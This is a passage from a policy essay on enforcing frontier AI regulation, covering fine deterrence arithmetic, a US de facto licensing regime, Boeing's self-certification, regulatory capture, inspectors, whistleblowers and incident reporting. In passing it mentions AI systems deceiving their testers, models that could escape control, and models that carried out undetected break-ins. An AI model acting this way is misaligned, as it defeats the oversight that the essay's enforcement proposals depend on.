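| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | 23 minutes | $300,000 | Certainty isn't enough for fewer than 50 violations |
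| European Union | $2.04 billion | 11 days | $204 million | 7.4% |

The state fines are too small to influence a company's decision about whether to delay a major model. They may still be enough to make a company file a report on time, since that takes little effort. The European fine could deter much more serious cheating, but only if officials impose something near the maximum.

For a fast-growing developer, the maximum European fine is also smaller than its current turnover would suggest, because the Act uses turnover from the previous financial year. If the developer had earned only $10 billion that year, the maximum would be $300 million, and the chance of punishment would have to exceed 50% to deter cheating.

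Being forced to withdraw a model could hurt the developer more than a fine. If the developer earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, losing all of that for three months would cost it $3.4 billion. But officials may hesitate to take a product away from millions of people and businesses, so developers may not expect them to do it.

### Licensing without a licensing law

The United States has stopped a release, although no American statute requires a licence for frontier AI. On 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs the head of the National Security Agency to use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other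 trusted partners. This part of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing.

Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from the public until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that after what happened to Anthropic, no developer could treat such a request as voluntary.

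Adam Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026), published in the legal journal Lawfare, describes the administration's oversight system as involuntary preapproval. It also notes that the administration has not published its framework, so the public doesn't know which models it covers. Conner works for a left-leaning think tank, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) makes the same charge of involuntary preapproval.

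An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system that had no basis in statute. But a developer that wants to sell its model this month may prefer to cooperate rather than wait to win a lawsuit next year.

These events show how quickly a government can act before harm occurs, and how officials can misuse that power. Anthropic was already fighting the Defense Department over limits on military use of its models. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that the withdrawal was meant to punish the company, and called the result an arbitrary form of licensing. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. Because the rules are secret, outsiders can't tell whether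 officials acted out of fear of the model or dislike of the company.

If approval depends on officials' goodwill, political favour becomes another proxy for safety, and a developer may gain more by pleasing the White House than by making its model safer. Conner wants Congress to let the president restrict a dangerous model temporarily, subject to compulsory disclosure and court review. Publishing the criteria and the reasons for each decision would make favouritism easier to detect, even if the test questions stayed secret.

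### How Boeing helped certify its own aircraft

A government that lacks expertise can delegate inspection to the company it regulates. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let employees of aircraft manufacturers carry out some of its certification work. These employees know the aircraft well, but the manufacturers pay their salaries.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The company wanted to avoid extra simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if its pilots needed any.

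In its final report, published in September 2020, a House of Representatives committee found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, and that some Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the agency knew of problems but didn't pass them on. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had perceived potential undue pressure. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines but including a criminal penalty of $243.6 million.

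The FAA also misjudged information it had, so deception doesn't explain everything. After the first crash, the agency estimated that without a fix, MCAS could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

The FAA's acting head told senators in 2019 that ending the delegation of safety work to manufacturers such as Boeing would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The frontier AI industry has far fewer companies, so its regulator could be much smaller. But today's AI laws also delegate a great deal. California holds each developer to a safety plan that the developer writes, and European officials read the results of tests that developers mostly run themselves. If the officials can't repeat those tests, they are relying on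 the developer much as the FAA relied on Boeing.

### Expertise, capture and moving abroad

Governments find it hard to hire people who could repeat the tests. The ordinary US federal pay scale tops out at about $200,000 a year, and experienced AI researchers can earn several times that. Even so, Lawfare reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 assessments of AI models, some of them unreleased. By May 2026 it had testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. Those agreements are voluntary, so the centre cannot insist on access to a model.

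EU governments have been slow to prepare to enforce the AI Act. 高 reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their contact points for enforcement. The AI Office can supervise frontier developers without the national authorities, but those authorities enforce many of the rules on how other companies use AI.

Mark, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a self-regulatory body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Industry fees would allow it to pay market salaries, and a government agency would supervise it. The drawback is that every member company would get a seat on the board, alongside independent directors. Mark accepts that companies might gain too much influence, but argues that they already influence AI policy through lobbying that the public can't see.

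Economists call this problem *capture*, meaning that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. It can happen without a bribe, since officials may depend on companies for information or hope to work for them later. In 2010 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that federal oil and gas inspectors in Louisiana had accepted gifts from companies, including tickets to sports events. One inspector had inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job there, and found no violations. An AI inspector who could multiply their salary by joining a frontier developer would face a stronger temptation. A waiting period between the two jobs would reduce that temptation, but would also make good inspectors harder to recruit.

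Lancieri's *AI regulation* (2025) argues that companies can also exploit differences between countries' rules if governments regulate separately, but that common rules are hard to agree on because each country wants its own AI industry to win. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that American limits on releases could slow domestic companies and help their Chinese rivals.

A developer's threat to leave is weaker when a law applies based on where it sells its models. The EU's rules apply to any company that supplies models in Europe, so a developer that still wanted European customers could not avoid the rules by moving its headquarters. It could still give up those customers or release its best models elsewhere first. Controlling sales also does little about a model that a company trains and uses only internally in another country, even though such a model could escape or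 carry out an attack across borders.

### How a weak rule can make AI less safe

A safety rule can backfire even when companies obey it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a general developer that builds an AI system and a specialist that adapts it for use in, say, hospitals. Each can pay to make the system safer or perform better. They share the revenue, which rises with both safety and performance. The government sets a minimum level of safety.

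In their basic example, each company gets half the revenue, and each unit of safety adds one unit of revenue. The cost of adding safety is the square of the amount added. Without regulation, each company adds 0.25, so the finished product's safety level is 0.5. The general developer receives 0.25 in revenue from safety and spends 0.25², or 0.0625, which leaves a profit of 0.1875.

Now suppose the government requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.4, which both companies already exceed. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4, because the general developer can now add none, knowing that the specialist must bring the product up to 0.4 to sell it. The general developer's profit rises because it earns half of 0.4, or 0.2, and spends nothing on safety. The specialist earns less than before but stays in business because it still profits from the product's performance.

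In this example, the rule backfires if the minimum is between 0.375 and 0.5. Below that range, the general developer would lose too much revenue by cutting its safety work. Above 0.5, the rule forces safety up. Laufer and colleagues prove that some minimum will backfire whenever costs follow this general pattern and both companies would invest in safety and performance even without regulation.

A rule that applies only to the general developer doesn't backfire in the model, but rules for both companies give the best result. If the general developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and both companies make more money than without regulation. Both would have gained from promising each other to invest more, but neither could trust the other to keep the promise.

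The model assumes that the government can measure safety, that nobody cheats, that customers pay more for safer products, and that the specialist can add whatever safety the general developer left out. A hospital software company may be able to stop an AI system from giving bad medical advice, but it probably can't remove the system's tendency to deceive its testers. If the company can't make up the shortfall, a strict rule would drive it out of business rather than make the product safer. Nobody has measured this backfiring in a real AI market. Still, the model is a reason to be wary of laws that regulate only the uses of AI, and it supports the decisions by the EU and California to regulate frontier developers directly.

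### Raising the chance of detection

If the fine is the European maximum of $2.04 billion, a 5% chance of punishment gives an expected penalty of $102 million, which is too little to deter a developer who would gain $150 million from a violation. A 10% chance gives $204 million, which is enough. Officials can therefore deter more violations without changing the fines by getting better at finding them.

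Governments could place inspectors inside the companies permanently, as American regulators do at nuclear plants and the largest banks. There is good evidence that inspection in general improves safety. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) studied California workplaces that the state had randomly chosen for safety inspections. Injuries fell by 9.4% compared with similar workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%, with no detectable loss of jobs. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) compared similar banks that received different amounts of supervision because supervisors spend more time on the largest banks in each district. The banks that got more attention held safer loans and did not grow more slowly or earn less.

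Resident inspectors can also miss serious problems or fail to act on them. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had inspectors at the plant and had considered ordering an earlier shutdown to check for cracks, but it let the reactor keep running. Its inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the owner expense had strongly influenced that decision. To meet sales targets, employees at Wells Fargo opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The bank's federal supervisor later admitted that its examiners had known in 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about employees gaming the incentive scheme and had not followed them up properly.

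Inspectors at a frontier developer would need authority to examine unreleased models, and their superiors would need to be willing to act on bad news. METR's staff at Anthropic already do some of this work, but only by agreement with the company. The nuclear regulator moves its resident inspectors after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to one plant. An AI regulator would probably need to rotate its inspectors sooner, since much of their value would come from comparing companies.

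Employees can see misconduct that inspectors miss. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in American health care, where whistleblowers can claim a share of the money the government recovers, but only 14% in industries without such rewards. Health care may differ in other ways, but the gap fits the idea that whistleblowers need compensation for risking their careers.

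AI laws do more to protect whistleblowers than to reward them. SB 53 forbids retaliation, and 高 reports that the EU has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI developers, but neither offers a share of the fine. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. The same share of a $1 million California fine would be $100,000 to $300,000, which might not tempt an employee whose shares in the company are worth millions. Large rewards might also lead an employee to wait for a violation to grow instead of raising it with a manager at once.

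A regulator can compare incident reports across companies and warn the others. Without a legal duty to report, officials depend on what developers choose to reveal. 高 notes that a leading member of the European Parliament complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that if OpenAI and Anthropic had kept quiet about their incidents in July, no independent institution would have discovered them. That is probably too strong for OpenAI, because Hugging Face had noticed the attack itself, but Anthropic had not detected its own models' break-ins when they happened. Freedman, who runs Fathom, and Hadfield support licensed verifiers. In response to the same failures, LawAI, a legal research institute, instead wants compulsory reporting backed by powers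 to investigate.

A legal duty doesn't guarantee honest reports either. If a developer thinks officials have a 1 in 5 chance of discovering a hidden incident, the penalty for hiding it must be more than five times the cost of reporting it to make reporting worthwhile. With a maximum fine of $1 million, reporting is worthwhile only if it costs the developer less than $200,000 in lost sales, lawsuits and embarrassment. Reporting a serious incident will often cost much more. California has just sued OpenAI over incidents that the company had partly disclosed, which might make other developers more reluctant to report.

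Aviation encourages people to report mistakes by protecting those who do. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to send confidential reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which does not regulate them. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it. The system has collected more than two million reports and led to many safety alerts, although nobody can say how much of the improvement in aviation safety is due to it. AI developers could get similar protection for honest mistakes, combined with much larger fines for concealment. The protection should not cover deliberate violations, because developers could then escape punishment just by reporting them.

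### Whether private bodies keep up better

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. Frontier developers released several generations of models in that time. Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, argue that private standards bodies can do better. In these bodies, companies, academics and other groups agree on how a technology should work, as they did for the internet and mobile phones. Their members know the technology, and different bodies can try competing approaches at the same time. A company can also adopt one standard in every country instead of following a different law in each.

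Mueller and Yoo admit that standards aren't binding and that companies may dominate the process, but they reply that critics should compare private standards with actual regulation rather than with an ideal regulator. That is a fair demand, given the Boeing case and the secret American framework.

However, their best examples involve cooperation that benefits those who cooperate. A phone that doesn't follow the network standard can't make calls, so its maker loses customers. A developer that ignores a standard against biological misuse loses little, and may even sell more because its model refuses fewer requests. Private bodies may write good safety standards quickly, but competition gives developers little reason to follow the expensive ones.

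Governments can also act fast when they have discretion. The Commerce Department took two of the world's most capable models off the market within days of an order that disclaimed any licensing power. It could act that quickly because it had not written detailed rules, but without those rules critics could not tell whether the decision was fair. Public consultation and appeals protect companies from arbitrary treatment, but they take time.

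The EU has tried to combine some of the speed of private standards with the force of law. Independent experts wrote a code of practice for general-purpose models in under a year, with comments from developers and many other groups. Developers that sign the code can use it to show they comply with the AI Act, and the AI Office can check whether they follow it. The experts can revise the code as models change without waiting for a new law, but developers will press for lenient wording in each revision.
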